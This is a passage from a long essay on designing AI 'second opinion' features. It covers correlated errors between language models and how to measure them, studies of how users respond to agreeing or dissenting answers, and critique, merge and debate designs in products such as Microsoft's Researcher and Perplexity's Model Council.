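Software can also test a model's answers for contradictions without knowing the right answer. For example, Gorbett and colleagues paired the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both must share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the data and the models' settings. It misses errors where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are then consistent.

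People make correlated errors too, but apparently fewer than AI models do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and reports an average of 0.77 between the three AI models it tested. These figures compare people with people and models with models, so they are only indirect evidence that a person's errors differ from a model's. The stronger reason to ask a person is that an expert can examine the case, notice that something is missing and ask about it.

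### How independence is lost

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, so a gap or bias in those texts can affect all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of 300 writing systems. On 172 of the 3,000 items, all four gave the same wrong answer. Some of these matches would occur by chance on difficult items, and models that get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. But where the texts are at fault, a fifth model trained on them would be unlikely to help, while a specialist's reference work might.

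Tran distinguished between two things a user can put in a follow-up message: an attitude ("that's wrong", "yes, that's correct") and an actual answer. Attitude alone almost never corrected an error. Answers, whether right or wrong, swayed the model, and plausible wrong ones led it to change many right answers to wrong ones. Users who paste the first answer into another chatbot, or mention their own guess, are therefore giving that chatbot the kind of input most likely to sway it.

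Asking the second model to grade the first answer also introduces correlated errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

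Sending the second model only the question avoids both problems. A synthesiser, a model that merges several answers into one, should come last because it has to read them all.

Two models with quite different training can still make the same mistake if the user leaves the same fact out of both conversations. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people consulted chatbots about medical scenarios they had been given. Two participants described the same life-threatening emergency. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other did not use those words, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying at home.

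A second chatbot given the second description would quite possibly have recommended aspirin too, because aspirin is reasonable advice for the headache described. The two would then have agreed despite the error in the message. Across the study, participants identified the condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time. OpenAI said that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models may well ask better questions, but they still depend on what the user tells them.

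Another study, described in Medical Economics, suggests that many models share the same weakness. Researchers took 21 models through 29 standard patient cases step by step. With complete information, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. When asked earlier in the process to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms, they failed more than 80% of the time. A panel of three or more such models answering the same question could do very well on a test that supplies every detail but advise a patient poorly when the patient leaves out half of them.

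Professionals have this problem too. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a newsletter for clinicians, leads with a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. One plausible reason is that a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early will tend to report the findings that fit it, so the chatbot reasons from a selective account. The chatbot may also favour the same diagnosis on its own. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which models showed cognitive biases familiar from human doctors, in many cases more strongly. If doctor and chatbot both favour the same wrong diagnosis, the chatbot's agreement will make the doctor more confident in it.

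Switching models doesn't supply a missing fact. It is more useful to ask the second source what else it would need to know before answering. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers behind the headache study, told Riddle that doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients might not think to mention.

### Measuring overlap before choosing a pair

Published correlations can narrow the field, but they come from other tasks and often from models that have since been replaced. A designer can measure the overlap directly:

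1. Collect several hundred questions in the words of real users. Establish the right answers without using any of the candidate models.
2. Give each candidate every question in a new conversation, without the first answer, and with the search tools and settings that the product will use.
3. Run the first model again as a baseline. A candidate should expose clearly more errors than this repeat does.
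4. Sort the questions into five groups: both right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, both wrong with the same answer, and both wrong with different answers.
5. Calculate the three rates below.
6. Remove an important detail from some of the questions and run them again. Count how often each candidate asks for the detail, and how often both models give the same wrong answer without it.

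| Rate | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Errors exposed | (only the first wrong + both wrong with different answers) / all wrong first answers |
| False alarms | Only the second wrong / all right first answers |
| Reliability of agreement | Both right / (both right + both wrong with the same answer) |

How models are run can create overlap in their errors that is unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that errors within one model clustered when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of example questions. The clusters disappeared when the model drew each answer independently. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and one small model accounted for most of it. Rotating the answer options is therefore a sensible precaution with multiple-choice questions.

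The precision of the result depends on the number of errors the first model makes. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and a candidate exposes half of its errors. With 100 questions there are only 10 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the exposed share runs from about 19% to 81%. With 500 questions it runs from about 36% to 64%. Telling two similar candidates apart may take thousands of questions, or a set that deliberately includes many on which the first model fails. In such a set the exposed share is still informative, but agreement will look less reliable than it is in ordinary use.

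The same counts give the pair's maximum accuracy. As Chen notes, choosing between existing answers can't succeed when all of them are wrong. If both models are wrong on 6% of questions, even a perfect judge of their disagreements would be right only 94% of the time. Actual methods of choosing may fall far short of that limit. On a mix of easier tests, four automatic methods Chen tried for picking the best model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain.

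When there are no known answers to score against, the contradiction test from Gorbett and colleagues gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, though a low count doesn't guarantee safety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to draw up a shortlist. It measures how well two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together as computer files, after allowing for length and character frequency. Replies that share more structure compress better as a pair. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

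The measurement needs repeating whenever a provider replaces either model. A more accurate second model will usually raise fewer false alarms, but results from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues suggest that its remaining mistakes may be more like the first model's.

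## Showing a second answer beside the first

The simplest design shows a second source's answer next to the first and leaves the comparison to the user. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that some commercial products already send one question to several models and display the replies side by side. This design raises accuracy only if users can tell a justified objection from a false alarm, which they have done poorly in most experiments so far.

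### Film reviews with a second verdict

Lu and colleagues ran three experiments with paid online workers in the United States. Each participant decided whether 20 film reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, were positive or negative. The correct answers came from the star ratings the reviewers had given the films. An AI model gave a verdict on every review and was right on 15 of the 20. Participants who got more than 65% right earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

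The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw a second opinion on every review, from workers who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's verdicts. In one group, the opinions came from the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, in another from three who agreed with it about half the time, and in the last from the three who agreed least.

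All three groups accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the control group but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's. With the second opinions that agreed most, overreliance fell by 12.0 points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Under the accuracy formula from the first section, the break-even error rate for those changes is 34%. The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.6 correct decisions in 100.

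The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The other columns below follow from those rates.

| Workers' agreement with the AI | Second opinions that were right | AI errors exposed (of 5) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (77%) | 72% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Medium (50%) | 52% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
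| Low (30%) | 42% | 3.7 | 10.3 |

The low-agreement workers were less accurate than random guessing, and no designer would knowingly use them as a second opinion. Even the high-agreement workers were slightly less accurate than the AI. When they disagreed with it, the AI was right more often than not, so a participant with no opinion about the review would have done best to ignore them.

The experiment left little room for a second opinion to help. The workers who supplied the second opinions came from a pool that averaged 64% accuracy. A participant who judged the disputed reviews for themselves with that accuracy, and followed the AI on the rest, would have been right about 77% of the time, compared with 75% for always following the AI.

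Few participants can have read the reviews properly. The 20 reviews total nearly 6,000 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Lu and colleagues reply that people who label data for pay often work this fast. That is a fair defence for data labelling, but someone asking about their own trip or illness has more reason to think. The experiment is good evidence of what people do with two bare verdicts when they give the question little attention.

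### How people responded to agreement and disagreement

Lu and colleagues also fitted a regression model to predict whether a participant will follow the AI on a particular review. The table converts the model's results into probabilities for a typical participant and review, using the second opinions that agreed with the AI most often.

| | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong |
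|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agrees | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagrees | 67% | 55% |

A disagreement lowered acceptance by 20 points when the AI was right and by 24 points when it was wrong, so participants reacted almost as strongly to mistaken objections as to justified ones.

Agreement did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI was wrong, they even followed it significantly less than people who saw no second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that participants judged the AI by the overall rate of disagreement and so trusted it less on every review. This would have taken less effort than working out who was right about each one. If so, a second source that often raises false alarms does harm even on questions where it raises none.

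Confidence did not track accuracy either. The group that saw the worst second opinions was no more accurate than the control group, but it was more confident in its correct decisions.

### The same opinions with an AI label

The second experiment, with 516 new participants, tested whether it matters who gives the second opinion. The researchers reused the judgements of the high-agreement and low-agreement workers. They told some participants that the judgements came from another worker, and others that the judgements came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm.

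Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions. Overreliance fell in all of them except the group that saw high-agreement opinions with the AI label. That group and the group that saw low-agreement opinions with the human label were significantly less accurate than the control group. The label itself had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

The opinions attributed to the "other AI" in this experiment were actually human judgements. The result suggests that users will treat an opinion much the same whether they believe a person or a machine produced it. It can't show what happens when a real second model answers, because that model would make different mistakes from a hurried film rater and would normally give reasons. Lu and colleagues call for studies with second opinions from real AI models.

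### Second opinions on request

In the third experiment, 336 people did the same task, and those outside the control group had to click a "Request" button to see a second opinion. The researchers hoped people would click mainly when the AI looked wrong, and so avoid most of the false alarms.

Only about a third of the participants who had a button for requesting a second opinion ever clicked it. Those who did were barely more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (in the high-agreement group, they asked on 51% of the reviews it got wrong and 47% of those it got right). In both groups with the button, underreliance rose significantly, while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly.

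An exploratory analysis of those who clicked at least once was more encouraging. Lu and colleagues matched each of the 31 people who did so in the high-agreement group with someone in the control group who was similar in characteristics such as age, education and score on a short reasoning test. Overreliance was 47% among those who clicked and 61% among their matches. Accuracy was 73% and 69% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that underreliance was about 20% in both groups. Among the 44 people who clicked in the low-agreement group, overreliance was also lower, but underreliance was higher and accuracy did not differ significantly.

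People chose whether to click, and those wary enough to ask for a second opinion might have rejected more of the AI's wrong answers anyway. Matching people on education and age does not account for that wariness. Underreliance also rose in the high-agreement group as a whole, so if it did not rise among those who asked, it must have risen among those who never saw a second opinion. The button offering a second opinion may have led people to doubt the first, or the matching may have failed to find comparable people.

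A button also doesn't help users who see no reason to press it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which people sought outside confirmation less often when using AI, and agreed with the AI more whether or not it was right. A fluent wrong answer gives users little reason to doubt it, so those who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one.

### Panels of one, three and five

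When two sources disagree, a third can give the user a majority. Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of AI advisers with 348 online workers in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again.

Participants first gave their own prediction. They then saw the advisers one at a time, each with a prediction and a short explanation, and had to identify which facts each adviser had relied on before making a final prediction. Unlike the film-review workers, they could not easily skip the material.

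The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a simple statistical model that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned the three facts that mattered most to each prediction into a plain-language explanation.

The main study had 260 participants, who saw one, three or five advisers. On their own, participants were right 64% of the time. Final accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. It rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. In the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly between panel sizes. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

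These gains are modest. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five advisers this rises to 84%. The trees learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors must have overlapped and their majorities would have been less accurate than that. Participants also did not always follow the majority. In the dating task, those with one adviser would have done better to copy it every time, which would have given them 70% accuracy.

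Several differences could explain why three advisers helped here while a second opinion did not help with the film reviews. The three advisers were equally accurate, whereas the film raters were less accurate than the AI. Participants here also had to commit to an answer and read the explanations. Finally, three advisers choosing between two options always produce a majority, while two advisers can tie. Neither study separates these causes, so the result does not show that adding a third chatbot to a pair would raise accuracy.

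In a further study with 88 people, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. Accuracy and reliance did not change significantly, but some ratings improved. In the dating task, for example, people found the human-like panel more useful. A designer who relied on user satisfaction might therefore add faces without improving accuracy.

### What one dissenter changes

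For panels of three advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba compared unanimous cases with cases where one adviser dissented. The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a right majority** | | | |
| All three agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| One dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Kept a right answer against a wrong majority** | | | |
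| All three agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| One dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time. With one dissenter, they gave it up 40% of the time. But a dissenter also made people much less willing to switch when the majority was right. Across all cases where participants started by disagreeing with the majority, their final accuracy was slightly lower with a dissenter than without one: 51% versus 57% for income, 47% versus 53% for reoffending, and 48% versus 57% for dating.

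When a question has only two possible answers, a user who disagrees with the majority always agrees with the dissenter. The dissent shows these users that they are not alone, whether or not they are right, but it doesn't introduce a new possibility. On an open question, a dissenting adviser might give an answer that the user had not considered, and the effect could be quite different.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of dissent, because the researchers did not assign agreement at random. Advisers probably disagreed more often about difficult cases, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the cases.

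Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views to make users think again. This makes sense when a source actually disagrees, but inventing a dissenter for every unanimous panel is harder to defend. If the differences in the table were entirely due to dissent, inventing one would help only where the majority was wrong in more than about 40% of the cases where it disagreed with users in the dating and reoffending tasks, and more than about 53% in the income task.

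A panel of five advisers could split four to one or three to two. After seeing a four-to-one split, participants became more accurate in all three tasks. A three-to-two split did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and it lowered participants' confidence in two. This may be why larger panels brought no further gain. They gave participants more opinions to read and sometimes ended in a near tie that few people could resolve.

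### Contradictory answers from one model

A designer can also show several answers from the same model. This is a weak check because a model often repeats its own mistakes, as discussed in the previous section. But when the answers differ, the user may read them more carefully.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people and a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? They took one correct passage (naming the United Kingdom) and one incorrect passage (naming Germany) from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They edited both to have the same structure and similar supporting details, then made paraphrases of each. Participants read one, two or three passages, in every combination of right and wrong, and answered three questions about the content.

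Passages that agreed were extremely persuasive. Of the 19 people who had the right answer beforehand and then read one or more passages that all gave the wrong answer, 18 switched to it. Among people who read three passages, a single contradiction reduced switching in both directions:

| Three passages | All three agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to a right majority | 11 of 12 (92%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
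| Switched from a right answer to a wrong majority | 8 of 9 (89%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The numbers are small, but the two rates fell by about the same amount. The contradiction made people follow the majority less, with no sign that it helped them recognise when the majority was wrong.

Lee and colleagues conclude that contradictions improved comprehension, but average scores were similar for people who read consistent and inconsistent passages. The benefit appeared only in a regression that adjusted for factors such as the share of correct passages, and it was significant for two passages but not for three. With two passages, "inconsistent" always means that one is right and one is wrong, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of noticing a contradiction from the effect of having a right answer on the screen.

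The researchers simulated models with accuracies from 50% to 98% by resampling their data. At every level, two passages led to somewhat better comprehension than one. Three led to worse comprehension at most levels, but this disadvantage disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. The researchers suspect that people with three passages skimmed them and counted how many gave each answer. One participant said they felt confident because two of the three passages named Germany.

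Some participants responded as the researchers hoped. One wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Others resolved the contradiction by choosing the passage that seemed more logical, read more fluently, or matched what they already believed, and none of these methods requires learning anything about Nobel prizes.

A single reply can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), users named inconsistencies as one of the features of ChatGPT's responses that influenced how much they relied on it.

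### A model's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues, whose test of GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers was discussed in the first section, also counted how often their 46 participants adopted a suggestion. Each suggestion came with a brief explanation, and participants did not have to choose either one.

Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions did a little better, at 29%. Showing an alternative did not make people much more selective, even on questions chosen because the model was unsure.

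The two suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. On questions about a long story, for example, a suggestion could direct readers to a passage they had missed. On tedious problems, people tended to use a suggestion as a shortcut instead of doing the work. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was right and most people who saw them answered wrongly, while most people without suggestions answered correctly.

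This design also lacks the warning that a real second opinion can give. If a model must always produce two different answers, they will differ on easy and hard questions alike, so the user can't tell from the difference whether the first is likely to be wrong. A designer who shows a model's top two answers needs to add a measure of doubt, such as how often the model gave each answer when asked repeatedly, and test whether that measure tracks accuracy.

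### How many answers to show

None of these four studies gave people live answers from two different chatbots, so any conclusions about layout are provisional. Still, the studies give little support for showing more than three answers. Five advisers were no better than three in the panel study, and three long passages were too many in the Nobel study.

Lee and colleagues suggest showing one output when the model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. Their simulation is an odd basis for this advice, because in it the advantage of two passages grew with accuracy. The break-even formula from the first section supports the advice better, but it also favours a second answer from a very accurate model when mistakes have serious consequences.

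When users can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right, a designer can use the rule from breast screening and add a third source only when the first two disagree. On a two-option question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among all three. In the earlier example, two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18 questions in 100. A third such source would get about 16 of those right, bringing the total number of correct answers to about 97, and users would read a third answer on only those 18 questions.

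This benefit is smaller when the first two sources make the same mistake, because the third source then never appears. It also depends on the user accepting the majority's decision, which participants in the panel study often did not do.

### Which answer to put first

Order affects what people believe. In the Nobel study, people understood less when an incorrect passage came first. Participants in the study by Xu and colleagues tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Two answers shown side by side at equal size may therefore not get equal attention.

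If one source is clearly more accurate on the user's kind of question, its answer should come first and be marked as the main answer. When a source that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time are presented as equals, users may split their choices between them. Lu and colleagues suggest telling users when each source does well and when it is likely to err, which would give them a better basis for choosing than the answers' position or style.

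If the sources are about equally accurate, the product can randomise the order so that the same model does not always benefit from coming first. Users will be just as likely to favour the first answer, but the designer can measure the effect by comparing how often people choose each answer when it comes first and when it comes second. On a phone, where one answer usually sits below the other, the designer also needs to check how many people scroll down to the second.

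Both answers should have a similar length and format. Otherwise users may prefer the more polished one, as some of Lee and colleagues' participants did. A practical layout might give each answer in one sentence, followed by the main reason for it, with the full text a click away. That would also reduce the amount of reading, which seems to have overwhelmed people who were shown three passages.

### How to mark the differences

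Two answers to the same question nearly always differ in wording, so highlighting every difference would make the important ones hard to find. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to questions that invite common misconceptions and sorted the differences into five types. Paraphrasing was the most common. The table applies these types to the visa question that caught out Mery Caldass.

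| Type of difference | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | "You can just board" and "You need authorization first" | State the conflict above both answers |
| Number of details | Only one reply mentions the ESTA | Highlight the extra requirement |
| Content of details | One reply discusses passports, the other length of stay | Mark any detail that affects what the user should do |
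| Depth of explanation | Both mention the ESTA, but one explains how to apply | Leave unmarked, or offer as further reading |
| Wording | "No visa is required" and "You don't need a visa" | Leave unmarked |

The case shows why comparing only the main answers is not enough. Two models could both have told Caldass that no visa was necessary, and the label "both models agree" would have been accurate even if only one reply included an important additional requirement. The label should therefore state what the answers agree on ("Both say you don't need a visa") and where they differ ("Only one mentions a travel authorization"). A green tick or the word "verified" would overstate what agreement shows, especially given how readily people followed unanimous advice in the panel and Nobel studies.

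When the answers conflict, the label can name the disputed fact and who could settle it, such as the airline or the immigration authority. Lu and colleagues recommend helping users compare the reasons behind conflicting answers, as do Tsuchiya and Baba, but neither study tested a layout that does so. Ordinary software can find the sentences that differ between two replies, but it cannot easily determine that leaving out the ESTA matters more than leaving out a remark about passports. Another model will therefore usually have to write the comparison, and it can make mistakes too.

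## Using a second model to criticise or merge answers

A model that reads two answers to mark where they differ can also write objections for the user to read, correct the first answer before the user sees it, or combine several answers into one. These designs give the user very different evidence, even when they use the same models.

| Design | What the user sees | In the Puerto Rico case |
|---|---|---|
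| Visible critique | The first answer and a reviewer's objections | "No visa needed", with a note that travellers may still need permission to board |
| Hidden revision | One answer, which a reviewer has already corrected | "No visa needed, but get an ESTA before you board" |
| Merged answer | One answer that a synthesiser wrote from several, perhaps with notes on their differences | Depends on whether the synthesiser kept the ESTA |

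A hidden revision is not a second opinion as defined in the first section, because the user sees only one judgement. It can still lead to better decisions by improving the answer, but the user gets no warning if the answer is bad.

### How the products work

Microsoft's Copilot assistant includes Researcher, a tool that searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Critique, which provides a hidden revision, and Council (Model Council in the product's menu), which provides a comparison of full answers.

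Critique works in sequence:

1. A GPT model from OpenAI plans the research, searches for material and writes a draft.
2. Claude, Anthropic's model, reviews the draft for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and important claims without a precise citation.
3. Claude produces an improved report, which the user receives.

Claude starts from the GPT draft, so its judgement is less independent than a fresh answer would be.

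Model Council keeps the models apart for longer:

1. GPT and Claude receive the same question, and each writes a complete report with its own citations.
2. Another model reads both reports and summarises where they agree, where they differ in substance or emphasis, and what each one adds.
3. The user receives the summary and both reports.

The AI search company Perplexity launched a feature in February 2026 that is also called Model Council but merges the answers. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), three models answer the question simultaneously, and a separate model combines their results into a single answer that shows where they agreed and where they differed. CIOL describes the feature as a way to spare users from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves. The combining model therefore has to both resolve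 disagreements and report them, and users have less reason to look at the reported disagreements the better it resolves them.

Microsoft's features are still in early access. According to Microsoft's support page, Model Council is available only to customers in Frontier, a programme for trying experimental features, who also have a Copilot licence and an administrator who allows Anthropic's models. Microsoft sets the same conditions for Critique. Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) and *Researcher Council* (2026) show that both features were "in development" when the company last updated its product roadmap, in August 2026. It planned to make Critique generally available in December.

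According to an earlier version of Microsoft's instructions, Critique ran automatically wherever Anthropic's models were available, but in the later version users have to select it from a menu. This change probably reduces how many reports get reviewed, since only about a third of the film-review participants ever clicked the button for a second opinion.

### What Microsoft's benchmark result means

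Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research tool. Harvard's D3 Institute says that 26 experts in fields such as medicine and law helped write the scoring criteria, which number about 39 per task. The criteria cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations.

Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced the test. The standard error was 1.90, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.7 points. The relative gain was 13.88%, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes a looser statement from Microsoft, that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher", which readers could easily take to mean higher than Researcher's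 own previous score.

A separate comparison with Microsoft's own single-model Researcher is more informative about the review's effect than the comparison with Perplexity. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than the single-model version for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, and it also improved citations. The overall gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. The Perplexity comparison can't show how much the review contributed, because the two products differ in many other ways.

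GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and a model from the same family wrote the drafts. Goel and colleagues found that models favour answers from models like themselves, but it is not obvious that this bias would raise the score of a version Claude had revised. The results are reasonable evidence that the review produces better reports.

They don't show that users catch more errors, because no users took part. The assistant in the first section is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right ones. Suppose a hidden review raises its accuracy to 85%.

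| Of 100 answers | Before review | After review, same user behaviour | After review, overreliance of 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 82.5 | 80 |

If users behave as before, they make better decisions while catching fewer errors, because there are fewer to catch. But if they accept 77% of the wrong answers because the report is more polished, the gain disappears. They might also accept more of the right answers, which would help. To find out, Microsoft would have to measure what readers do with the reports.

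### Reading one side or both

A visible critique works only if people can judge the argument in it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 online workers, who each decided whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others.

The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another read a short explanation in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and argued for it. A third read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often these three groups judged claims correctly when the verdict in the one-sided explanation was right and when it was wrong.

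| | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

People were worse off with a convincing wrong explanation than with no help. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

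Showing both sides reduced overreliance from 65% to 44%, but it raised underreliance from 13% to 27%. The two-sided group had no single verdict to accept or reject, so its figures are based on how often its judgements matched the verdict the other group saw. By the formula in the first section, the break-even error rate is 14 / (21 + 14), or 40%. ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on only 22% of the claims, so showing both sides led to about 6 fewer correct decisions per 100. If the effects on users were the same with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, there would be about 12 fewer.

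With 16 people per group, these estimates are rough. The two-sided explanations were also no better than the Wikipedia passages on their own.

In about 42% of cases, participants said they chose the side that seemed stronger, which helps explain the result. One wrote that the supporting side "seems like it's trying too hard". But ChatGPT could make a good case for a false claim. One such claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, and fifth, which was correct, when arguing against it. Both explanations cited Wikipedia, and a reader who didn't know the ranking had no way to choose between them.

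In another 27% of cases, participants noticed that both explanations supported the same answer. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, from 2023) sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which was a useful sign that the side was weak. Newer models can probably argue either side competently, so users may no longer get that sign.

### When a second model really disagrees

Si and colleagues had one model argue both sides on demand, whereas *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) used two models that actually gave different verdicts. The 178 participants read 20 reviews of Chicago hotels and decided which were genuine and which came from people who had never stayed there. The models were simple text classifiers, not chatbots, and explained their verdicts by highlighting words in the review.

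One group of participants saw only the first model's verdict, and a second also saw the words that supported it, highlighted. A third group saw what the second group saw, followed by the second model's opposite verdict with its supporting words highlighted. A fourth saw the first model's verdict, with that model's evidence for and against it highlighted in different colours.

Participants who saw the second model's dissent overrelied significantly less than those who saw only the first model's explanation, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Dissent also reduced overreliance more than showing one model's evidence for and against, so the extra information can't fully explain the effect. However, only the dissent group saw a second verdict, which may have reduced overreliance more than the argument did.

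Accuracy in this experiment could have stayed the same even if people had simply started rejecting right verdicts as well as wrong ones, although Reingold and colleagues reason that it would have fallen. The researchers chose only reviews on which the models disagreed, and the first model was wrong on 8 of the 20. With 40% of the verdicts wrong, a 15-point fall in overreliance cancels out a 10-point rise in underreliance. If the first model had been wrong in only 20% of the disputes, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

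Participants who saw the dissent also reported the least trust in the AI, and a few said they followed whichever model had highlighted more words. The experiment shows that a real disagreement makes people follow the first model less, but not that they learn when to follow it.

### Devil's advocates and debates

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not there is a good reason to. An AI version is easy to build. Si and colleagues told ChatGPT to explain why each claim was false. Reingold and colleagues retrained a classifier to reverse its verdict on a chosen review. This worked for about 80% of the reviews, and the classifier stayed about 88% accurate overall.

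A designer can get a second model to object to almost anything, so an objection by itself is no evidence that the first answer is wrong. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and a devil's advocate objects to every answer, an answer with an objection still has an 80% chance of being right.

A reviewer that can also return "no objection" gives the user more information. In Tanveer's experiment, for example, nearly all the objections from the reviewer from the other model family were justified. A devil's advocate makes more sense for questions without a single right answer, such as whether to accept a job offer, where the user wants to hear the best case against a plan. The product should then make clear that it asked for the objection.

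Debate extends the two-sided design by having two models argue for opposite answers over several turns, each responding to the other, while a person judges who is right. Si and colleagues compare their paired explanations to a single-turn debate. Another turn might have helped with the claim about Joe Torre, because the side arguing "false" could have quoted the sentence that gave his rank.

This works only if the judge can check the quotation; otherwise the other side can invent one. A debate also makes every question look contested and gives the user even more to read. For everyday questions, a designer could reserve debate for cases where two models have independently given different answers and the question matters enough to justify the time.

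### Do explanations help people spot errors?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight answers with the model's reasoning and eight without it.

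The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about 4 judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that explanations do harm. But even these students, who could work out many of the answers themselves, got no visible benefit from seeing the reasoning.

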